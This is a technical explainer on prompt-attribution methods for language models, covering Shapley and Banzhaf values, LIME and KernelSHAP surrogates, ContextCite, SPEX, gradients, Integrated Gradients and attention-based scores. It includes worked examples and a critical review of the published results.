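Caching still requires a response for every subset, so Naudot and colleagues also propose a sliding window. This method computes Shapley values for a few neighboring parts at a time, keeps all the parts outside the window in the prompt, and averages each part's results over the windows that contain it. A window of one part gives leave-one-out scores, and a window as long as the prompt gives ordinary Shapley values.

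The paper's proof that this shortcut violates efficiency and symmetry uses four parts and a window of two. The sets {a, b} and {b, c} are each worth 1, the set of all four parts is worth 2, and every other set is worth 0. The attributions printed in the paper are wrong because they leave out the parts outside the window, which the algorithm keeps.

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
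| As printed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Following the algorithm | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |

In the last window, for example, a and b are already in the prompt and are together worth 1. Adding either c or d alone lowers the value to 0, and adding the other then raises it to 2, so c and d each get ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 1/2. The conclusion still holds after the correction, because the total is 13/4 when it should be 2, and a and c get different attributions although they play identical roles in the game.

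With a window of two and the three passages in the order A, B, C, the attributions are 3, 1.5 and 2 nats. A and B state the same fact, and A gets twice as much only because it is at the edge of the prompt and B is in the middle. A sliding window can handle duplicates only if they are close together. If C is between A and B, no window contains both copies, and the attributions are again 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C.

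Naudot and colleagues tested the methods mainly to illustrate their theory. They gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, with a little randomness in the responses. They compared each method's attributions with those of the full calculation without caching. Across list lengths, the cached version agreed with the full calculation most consistently, a window of three was less stable, and leave-one-out fluctuated most. Some of the cached version's agreement is expected, because it performs the same calculation with fewer random draws.

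The reductions in computation are easier to interpret. For ten symptoms, the full calculation takes 10,240 responses without caching and 1,024 with it. A window of three takes at most 64, and leave-one-out takes 11. The measured times, averaged over only two runs for each list length, followed the same pattern. Since the benchmark was another set of Shapley values based on the same similarity scores, the experiment can't show whether any of these methods found the symptoms the model relied on.

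## How do local surrogate models work?

A Shapley value averages what a part adds across many ablations. A surrogate model puts the same kind of runs to a different use. The analyst fits a simple formula that predicts the target score from the parts present, and takes the attributions from the formula:

1. Draw a set of ablations, each of which keeps some parts of the prompt and removes the rest.
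2. Run the model on each one and record the target score.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the score from the parts, coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent.
4. Use the fitted weights as attributions.

Most surrogates are linear, so for d parts the prediction is

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Each zᵢ is 1 or 0, and b is the prediction for a prompt with no parts. The surrogate is local because it covers only variations of one prompt, so a new surrogate must be fitted for each prompt.

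LIME, the 2016 method from the newsgroup example, chooses b and the weights w to minimize

Σ π(z) × [v(z) − g(z)]² + λ × R(w)

The sum runs over the sampled ablations, v(z) is the recorded score, and π(z) sets how much each ablation counts. In LIME, ablations closer to the original input count more, according to a function that Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a heuristic choice. R(w) is a penalty that favors small or few weights, and λ sets its strength.

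### How the weighting changes the credit

The choice of π can change the attributions completely. The three passages from the first section allow only eight ablations, so an analyst can run them all and fit the surrogate without a penalty.

If all eight count equally, the best weights are 2.5 nats for A, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C, and b is 0.5. Each passage is present in half of the ablations, independently of the others. Its weight is therefore the average value of the prompts that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. For A, this is

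(4 + 4 + 6 + 6) / 4 − (0 + 0 + 4 + 6) / 4 = 2.5

These are the same Banzhaf values that TokenSHAP's calculation gave. A part's Banzhaf value is the average of what it adds to every possible set of the other parts, with all sets counted equally. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) shows that an equally weighted linear fit over all subsets gives Banzhaf values for any number of parts.

Now suppose that nearly all the weight falls on the full prompt and the three prompts that lack one passage. The same regression then gives 0, 0 and 2 nats, the leave-one-out attributions. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting that produces Shapley values. For an ablation that keeps k of d parts, it is

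π(z) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) × k × (d − k) ]

KernelSHAP is the regression with these weights. The denominator is zero for the empty prompt and the full prompt, so both get infinite weight and the surrogate has to match the model's output on them exactly. With 20 parts, a prompt that keeps either one or 19 of them gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a prompt that keeps ten.

| Ablations that count most | Attributions | A | B | C | Sum | Variance explained |
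|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, and prompts lacking one passage | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −20% |
| Empty and full prompts, then very small and very large sets | Shapley values | 7/3 | 7/3 | 4/3 | 6 | 57% |
| All equally | Banzhaf values | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 68% |

The last column is R², the share of the variation in the eight values that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ [v(z) − g(z)]² / Σ [v(z) − average v]²

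A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts less accurately than guessing the average every time. The leave-one-out surrogate, with b set so that it matches the full prompt, predicts six of the eight prompts perfectly. It is off by 4 and 6 nats on the two prompts that lack both A and B. Banzhaf values have the highest R² because they come from the equally weighted regression, which maximizes R², so their high R² is not independent evidence in their favor.

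Banzhaf values also shrink quickly when several passages repeat a fact. If five passages state a fact worth 4 nats, each one adds something only when the other four are absent, which is true of 1 in 16 sets. Each passage therefore gets 0.25 nats, for a total of 1.25. Shapley values would give each passage 0.8 nats, for a total of 4.

### ContextCite

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took an early step toward explaining generated text in *A Causal Framework for Explaining the Predictions of Black-Box Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2017). Their method generates many variations of an input sentence and uses logistic regression to estimate how strongly each output word depends on each input word. ContextCite instead fits one surrogate to the whole response, or to a selected sentence of it:

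1. Split the supplied context into sentences.
2. For each ablation, keep every sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and delete the rest.
3. Rescore the original response and convert its probability p to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear surrogate with LASSO, a regression that adds λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) to the squared error.

Step 3 converts the probability to a score with no upper or lower limit, because a linear formula could otherwise predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. For a long response, whose probability is tiny, the converted score is almost equal to the log-probability. The difference matters for short, near-certain statements, where a rise from 98% to 99% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability but 0.7 to the converted score.

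The LASSO penalty sets a context sentence's weight to zero unless a nonzero weight improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. ContextCite weights all ablations equally, so apart from the penalty, it estimates Banzhaf values. To explain one sentence of the response, it uses the probability of that sentence given the response so far, and it reuses the same model runs for every response sentence.

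In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate to only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but only two of the sentences mattered much. The scores fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

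When few sentences matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences would therefore require only about 15% more ablations. This statistical result depends on the coin flips in step 2 being independent.

To check whether only a few sentences usually matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The count was often small for news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. Like leave-one-out, this check misses repeated facts, so some statements may depend on more sentences than were counted.

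The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity. The main test used two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. It measured fidelity in two ways. One was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences. The other was the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the model's actual probabilities on random ablations. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, and using up to 256 could improve it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favored ContextCite.

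The second measure favors ContextCite somewhat, because it uses the same kind of half-empty contexts that the surrogate was fitted on. A random ablation of a 98-sentence context usually keeps 39 to 59 sentences, so the surrogate mostly describes how the model behaves with about half of the context missing. The removal test is more convincing because it leaves the context almost intact. KernelSHAP did worse than ContextCite on that test, especially with few ablations.

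Fidelity was lower when the parts were single words, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than it does sentences, or because words depend more on each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few ablations and checking the surrogate's predictions against them. This takes little compute and can expose a bad fit, but a small check could easily miss the problem of repetition, because if a fact appears five times, only 1 in 32 random ablations removes every copy.

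### Text-only models and long inputs

ContextCite needs the response's probability, which many commercial systems don't reveal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed MExGen to work without it. MExGen turns the model's output into a number using a function they call a scalarizer. When probabilities are available, it uses the log-probability of the original response, averaged over its tokens. Otherwise, it generates a new response for every ablation and measures how well the new response matches the original.

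Besides similarity measures such as BERTScore, researchers have tried two scalarizers that use another model to compare the responses. One measures the probability that a second language model assigns to the original response, given the new one. The other uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each word as a point in a space of meanings and measures the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into those of the other. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate, as LIME does.

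MExGen handles long inputs by first scoring paragraphs or sentences, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words and scoring the resulting mix of parts. Suppose an article has 40 sentences of 20 words each, and the method uses ten runs per part. Scoring all 800 words at once would take 8,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 400, and splitting three of them into words leaves 97 parts, which take another 970. If an important word is in a sentence with a low score, the method never examines that word separately.

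Its version of LIME, called C-LIME, also limits how many parts it removes at once. This keeps the ablations close to the original prompt, but it can hide the effect of a repeated fact. In the three-passage example, a limit of one gives A and B scores of zero, as leave-one-out does. A limit of two, with equal weights, gives them 2.25 nats each, because some ablations now remove both copies. With five copies, any limit below five would hide the fact's effect completely, because at least one copy would always remain.

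Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on two sets of news articles and one set of reading questions by removing the top-ranked parts of the text and measuring how far the score fell. They compared it with Captum's version of LIME and with PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method that gives clusters of tokens a shared score. Both methods were allowed at least as many model runs as MExGen. Captum's version was also given the same sentences and phrases, so its lower faithfulness can't be due to how it split the text. The version of the paper published in 2025 also reports that MExGen was more faithful than explanations from language models themselves.

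### What a linear surrogate can't express

A linear surrogate assumes that a passage adds the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. In the three-passage example, that assumption causes large errors:

| Passages present | Value | Linear surrogate | With an A–B interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A or B | 4 | 3 | 4.25 |
| A and B | 4 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
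| C with A or B | 6 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 | 5.75 |

The linear surrogate counts the fact twice when both A and B are present, and gives C credit for a detail that the model can't use alone. No choice of weights fixes this, but adding a single term for the combination of A and B raises the explained variance from 68% to 97%.

Such a term is called an interaction. SPEX looks for the important ones by writing the value function as

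v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

Here S is the set of parts present and T runs over every possible set of parts. The coefficient F(T) counts positively when an even number of T's parts are present and negatively when an odd number are. For A and B together, F is −1.25, so the term adds 1.25 nats when exactly one of them is present and subtracts 1.25 when both or neither are. The coefficients for single passages are −1.25, −1.25 and −0.75, and multiplying them by −2 gives the Banzhaf values. Shapley values follow from the same coefficients:

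φ(i) = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|, over all T that contain i and have an odd number of parts

For passage A, this is −2 × (−1.25 + 0.25 / 3), or 7/3.

With 100 parts, there are about 79 million sets of up to five parts, far too many to test separately. Kang and colleagues rely on most coefficients being close to zero. They design each group of ablations to yield a few hundred sums of coefficients. Because large coefficients are rare, many of these sums contain only one. To identify which one, they repeat the group with a selection of parts switched from present to absent or from absent to present. An interaction's coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of its parts, so the pattern of sign changes over several repeats identifies the interaction. SPEX chooses the selections using an error-correcting code from digital communications, so that small coefficients don't make the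 pattern unreadable.

Kang and colleagues compared the fitted surrogates on 10,000 new random ablations per example. They used a sentiment classifier for movie reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and DROP questions involve counting, sorting or arithmetic. The table gives the average R² for some of the lengths they tested.

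| Task and number of parts | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf values | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |

KernelSHAP scores very poorly, with a negative R², but Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values are meant to add up to the right total, not to predict random ablations. A random ablation of several hundred words keeps about half of them, so Shapley values predict a score near the midpoint between the scores for the empty and full prompts. If the real score with half the words is not near that midpoint, every prediction is off by a similar amount, which would explain much of the negative R².

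The HotpotQA rows seem to conflict with ContextCite's good results on the same dataset, but the studies used different models and measures. Kang and colleagues also replaced sentences with the unknown-word token instead of deleting them. ContextCite's surrogate only had to rank the ablations by their effect, which a linear formula can do even when it gets the sizes of the effects wrong. Linear weights may therefore be good enough for finding the important sentences but poor at predicting what happens when several are missing.

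In one case, GPT-4o mini answered a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from five people on the track. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" is true, the model answered "False" 92.1% of the time. KernelSHAP attributed this wrong answer to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing those words.

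A related test used the small Llama model, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, a remark that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gave another reason not to pull the lever.

### Finding interactions with fewer runs

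SPEX needed 31,488 runs for a prompt with 93 to 215 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. In the three-passage example, A and B have large coefficients both separately and together.

Decision trees are good at learning such patterns. A tree for the example could first check whether A is present and, if not, whether B is. If either is present, the tree checks for C. It returns 0 nats without the fact, 4 with the fact alone and 6 with the fact and C, which reproduces the whole table. ProxySPEX fits hundreds or thousands of small trees to random ablations, with each new tree correcting the errors of earlier ones. A short calculation converts the trees into the coefficients F(T), and about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve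 the trees' accuracy in two tasks.

For a prompt with 100 parts, the tests by Butler and colleagues would take about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. ProxySPEX predicted the effects of new ablations better than LASSO, the regression that ContextCite uses, and its advantage grew with the number of runs. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the top of this range. ProxySPEX also found groups of parts whose removal changed the output more.

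Most of the direct evidence for the pattern comes from a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images with captions, neither of which generates text. The better predictions on HotpotQA and DROP are indirect evidence that it also holds for text generation. The trees did poorly in simulations with strong five-part interactions and no smaller ones inside them. Both teams acknowledge that readability is another limit, since few people can make sense of 200 interactions. Converting the coefficients to Shapley values gives a shorter explanation but hides the interactions again.

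### One surrogate for many prompts

All of these methods fit a new surrogate for every prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) trains a surrogate once for a given model and task, using only the model's text. The surrogate is an energy-based model, a network that gives each combination of prompt and response a number, called its energy, which is low when the two fit together. It learns to give real pairs lower energy than mismatched ones. Some of the mismatched pairs contain a response from a person or another model, and others combine pieces of two different conversations.

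A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given response sentence. Training rewards it when the selected sentences have low energy with the response sentence and the remaining prompt sentences have high energy, and penalizes long selections. Building the training data took 20,000 queries to the model, but each later explanation takes none. A text-only version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so the trained method uses fewer queries in total beyond 20 prompts.

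The trained method is also less faithful than LIME. Rezaee and colleagues tested both on short biographies that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote from lists of facts. They had each model rewrite the biography from only the facts a method selected, and then from only the remaining facts, and measured how much better the first version preserved the sentence being explained. When a separate model judged whether the new text still implied the sentence, the trained method scored 0.108 for Llama and 0.228 for Gemma, while LIME scored 0.131 and 0.250. Random selections scored below −0.24. When the models explained their own output, Llama scored lower than both methods (0.066) and Gemma scored higher (0.289).

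The gap was much wider when Rezaee and colleagues rescored the original sentence instead. The trained method scored 0.124 and 0.204, LIME scored 0.421 for both models, and matching words between the facts and the biography scored 0.725. They attribute the high scores to copied wording. But the models' task was to restate the listed facts, so shared words are good evidence of which fact a sentence came from.

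A more basic reason for caution is that the trained method explains a new prompt by relying on which prompt sentences usually go with which responses. It doesn't remove anything from the prompt and run the model again, and Rezaee and colleagues call their approach observational, not causal. If the model misreads a fact in an unusual way, the method may select the sentence that would normally lead to such a response.

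## Can attributions be read from gradients and attention?

Nearly all the methods so far change the prompt and run the model again, sometimes thousands of times. Gradients and attention weights require much less computation. The model already computes attention weights when generating text, and a single backward pass through the network, from the target score to the input, gives the gradients for every token at once.

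### What a gradient measures

A gradient is the rate at which the target score changes as one number in the input changes. For the linear function f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradients are 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its input gives the exact contributions relative to an input of zeros. Gradient methods treat a language model as if it were linear around the real prompt. Each token enters the model as an embedding, so an analyst can score a token by multiplying every number in its embedding by that number's gradient and adding up the products. Adding up the sizes of the gradients instead shows how sensitive the score is to a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered it.

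A gradient measures the rate of change at one point, so it can poorly predict the effect of a large change such as removing a word. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

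Language models have the same problem when they are nearly certain. The earlier formula for the gradient of a token's log-probability can be rearranged as

∇ log p(w) = (1 − p(w)) × [∇u(w) − average ∇u of the other tokens]

where the average weights the other tokens by their probabilities. If the prompt makes a token 99% likely, the first factor is 0.01 and every part of the prompt gets very little credit for it. This doesn't affect the ranking of the parts for that one token. In a total for the whole response, however, the tokens that the prompt settled most firmly may hardly count.

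### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on a single point by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

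The method's best-known property is completeness, which is the same requirement as efficiency for Shapley values:

Σ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

Two passages that state the same fact show how this works. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the score in nats be

f(a, b) = 4 × (a + b − ab)

Either copy of the passage alone adds 4 nats, and both together also add 4. The gradient for a is 4(1 − b), which is zero when b is present, so plain gradients assign zero to both copies, as leave-one-out does. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient falls linearly from 4 to 0. Its average is 2, so each copy gets 2 nats and the two sum to the correct total of 4.

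Shapley values, which average over many paths, give the same answer here because this function is linear in each variable separately. The two methods can differ for other functions, such as the minimum of two numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues show that any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a complete attribution, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions.

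Software approximates the integral by dividing the path into steps and averaging one gradient from each. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, n steps in the two-passage example leave 1/n of the score change unexplained: 5% with 20 steps, 2% with 50 and 0.5% with 200. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 steps are enough in practice.

### When the model switches experts

Nguyen found that that advice fails for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models replace one block of each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for every token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and weights their outputs.

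Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness only if the score changes continuously along the path. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router may switch experts as the embeddings move from zeros to their real values, making the score jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. If a score were flat except for one jump of 4 nats, every gradient would be zero and Integrated Gradients would explain none of the change, however many steps it used.

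Nguyen ran the method on 60 questions, both with the router choosing experts afresh at every step and with it restricted to the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, whose weights could still vary. The residual is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in score, as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100% when the estimate overshoots. With routing recomputed, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. With routing frozen, it fell from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. At 200 steps, the residual was lower with frozen routing than with recomputed routing on 57 of the 60 questions.

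Switching between experts therefore seems to cause most of the error. A coding mistake is unlikely, because the same software gave almost exact results on a linear model. Short trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave large, erratic residuals. Freezing changed these substantially but didn't bring them close to zero. It also means that the attributions no longer include a word's effect on which experts the model uses.

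For comparison, Nguyen tested Steerling-8B, the masked diffusion model trained with an "absent" token. While generating the text, the model sets the order in which it fills in masked positions. The attribution run replays that order, so it can't change along the path.

| Steps | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 128% |
| 8 | 88% | 72% |
| 32 | 47% | 74% |
| 128 | 26% | 27% |
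| 256 | 18% | 21% |
| 512 | – | 24% |
| 1,024 | – | 15% |
| 2,048 | – | 13% |

The residual generally falls with more steps, as the theory predicts, but it falls slowly. About a fifth of the change is still unexplained at 256 steps, which is near the top of the recommended range. Unlike the freezing experiment, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because the two models also differ in size, design and training data. An ordinary autoregressive model without experts would have been a useful third case.

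### Does completeness matter?

Despite the large residuals, the rankings on OLMoE were informative. Nguyen removed the highest-ranked tokens first and compared the effect on the score with that of removing tokens in random order. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of the generated tokens. In the insertion test, which restores the highest-ranked tokens first, it did better for 78%. An uninformative ranking would do better about half the time. The size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

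Completeness is therefore a poor test of whether a method has found the important tokens. It concerns only the total, so a method that gave the whole score change to the first token of every prompt would pass. Nguyen also cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods which are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing on some tasks. But completeness matters to anyone who reads the attributions as amounts. If the residual is 47%, saying that a word contributed 2 nats means little, even if it was the most important word. The result also shows only that Integrated Gradients ranks tokens better than a random order does, not that it ranks them as well as ablations would.

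The trade-off is similar when researchers assign credit to a model's internal components instead of its input. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradients cover all the components in one backward pass but may miss the ones that cause the output.

### Why attention weights are not attributions

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. To update a given position, a head compares that position's query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for every token i it can see, and turns the results into weights:

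λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The head outputs Σ λᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value vector that carries token i's information. The weights λᵢ are positive and add up to 1, so they look like shares of credit.

But a token adds λᵢvᵢ to the output, so a large weight on a tiny value vector adds little. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to "Tennessee", whose value vector has length 2. "Tennessee" then adds a vector of length 0.4, five times as long as the first token's 0.08, even though its weight is a quarter as large.

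This pattern is common in real models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and similar models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads, although it carries little information; such a token is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token has unusually small value vectors and attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

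An attention sink may still affect the model's computation, however. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that a sink's value vectors tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens. When the researchers set the first token's value vectors to zero in most layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, heads with weak outputs shifted toward the direction of the meaningful tokens. They conclude that the sink keeps stray attention from adding noise. Even so, attention to the sink doesn't show which part of the prompt's content led to the response.

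After a few layers, the vector at the position of "Tennessee" also contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to that position is not the same as attention to the word.

Several experiments tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and found that the weights often didn't correlate with the gradients. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that led to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects of these changes better than the attention weights did.

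*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) reviews this debate. It describes the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when it is one. It also cites a method for training models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Most of this work used older classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A modern language model has hundreds of heads, and attention in some of them may show which words the model relies on, even if the average across heads does not.

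### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) starts from that possibility. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini is given a football report and answers that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. The report lists three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and one head in layer 19 attends strongly to exactly those numbers. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words, and averaging all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

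Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores part i as

a(i) = Σₕ θₕ × Aₕ(i)

The sum runs over every head in every layer, and Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to part i, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficients come from ablations:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts with the model's responses.
2. For each one, run 32 ablations that each hide a random half or so of the context's tokens, and rescore the response.
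3. Choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the rescored values, converted to log(p / (1 − p)).

To hide a token, AT2 stops every head from attending to it. This keeps the other tokens in their places and needs no placeholder.

The training takes about 64,000 forward passes, the same number needed to produce 2,000 explanations with a surrogate model fitted to 32 ablations each. After that, explaining a new response needs no ablations. Even if the software has to recompute the attention weights, scoring takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

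Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions. They used the ContextCite paper's two measures, removing the five highest-ranked parts for the first. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the size of the gradients, and did about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each response with many ablations. These results held even for Phi-3.5-mini, on which averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

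A more practical test used the scores to discard less important passages from 4,000 HotpotQA questions before the model answered again. The answers improved more than when averaged attention or a 32-ablation surrogate supplied the scores.

These results are good evidence that attention contains the information needed for attribution, at least when ablations are used to determine which heads matter. Unlike the energy-based surrogate, AT2 uses the model's attention weights on the new prompt. But its coefficients are the same for every prompt, so it can't adjust if a head's function varies between prompts. It also can't discount individual tokens within a head, only the whole head, so a token with a small value vector may still get too much credit.

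*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, predicting how the text would change if the model couldn't attend to a region of the image. The method learns only from cases with correct final answers, so its attributions may be less reliable for errors, which developers often want to explain.

### Combining gradients with attention

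Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduced, takes the value vectors into account. For each generated token, it computes the gradient of that token's logit with respect to each number, c, in a layer's attention output. Token i's score in that layer is

H(i) = ReLU(Σ_c gradient_c × λᵢ × vᵢ_c)

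A token scores high if the layer attends to it and its value vector raises the logit. The ReLU discards tokens that lower the logit. Grad-ELLM also replaces the softmax weights with a scaling that keeps a few tokens from receiving nearly all the attribution, and then combines the layers. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it had the best average on one of two faithfulness measures, though on one model its lead was only 0.520 to 0.517. No method clearly led on the other measure.

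Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second-order terms, which measure how the gradients themselves change. Their score is

a(i) = M(i) × [½ S(i) + ½ K(i)]

M(i) is token i's share of the attention flowing through the layers to the predicted position, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S(i) is the curvature of the log-probability, estimated from its second derivatives (the Hessian). K(i) measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution changes when token i is masked, so it is a form of leave-one-out. All three are positive or zero, so HETA can't show that a token made the output less likely.

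Their argument for curvature is weaker than it looks. They say Integrated Gradients is wrong to return zero for the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0), because raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output. But the function is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change in output to divide between x₁ and x₂. The curvature there is also zero, and in the smooth version of the example it shrinks about as fast as the gradient.

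Duplicated passages make a better case for using second derivatives. When both copies are present, the gradients of 4(a + b − ab) are zero, but the second derivative with respect to a and b is −4. A measure that included this interaction would detect both copies. The definition in HETA's appendix includes it, but the algorithm's estimate keeps only the curvature within each token's own embedding, so it would miss the interaction.

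Pramanik and colleagues report that on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on three datasets with a faithfulness measure called Soft-NC, and no other method scored above 2.05. However, Huang and Chan found that this measure can reward a method for the number of words it perturbs. Pramanik and colleagues also replaced the internal signals of highly ranked tokens and measured the effect on the output. The effects correlated at 0.78 with HETA's ranking and 0.41 with a gradient ranking. In their tests across four models, removing the curvature term did less damage than removing either the masking or the attention term, so much of HETA's advantage may come from those two.

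Some of the reported figures are hard to accept. One measure scales the total credit to 1, then subtracts the credit on irrelevant text from the credit on relevant text. The result can't exceed 1, yet HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10.

The running times that Pramanik and colleagues report are also puzzling. They give 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens with GPT-J on one A100 processor. Masking each token in turn would require about 500,000 runs of the model, which would take well over an hour even at the processor's top speed. For examples of 2,048 tokens, they report 1,230 seconds, or 580 with a simplified Hessian and the prompt split into overlapping windows. These changes lowered a deletion-based faithfulness score only from 0.58 to 0.55, but windows can miss the influence of a word far from the text being explained.

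## How is credit traced through text the model itself wrote?

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps often restate the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that a crate holds 12 eggs and Ana buys 3 crates. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then answers "36". The reasoning now contains everything required for the answer, so the model can produce it with little use of the prompt.

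An analyst who holds the reasoning fixed and rescores only the answer will therefore find almost no effect. As a hypothetical example, deleting the sentence about the 3 crates might lower the probability of the answer from 99% to 98%, a loss of 0.01 nats, but lower the probability of the step "3 × 12 = 36" from 50% to 1%, a loss of 3.9 nats. The prompt acted on the step, which the answer's score doesn't include. Holding earlier text fixed avoids the self-attribution fallacy but misses such indirect effects, as it did with "dog" and "noir" in the translation example.

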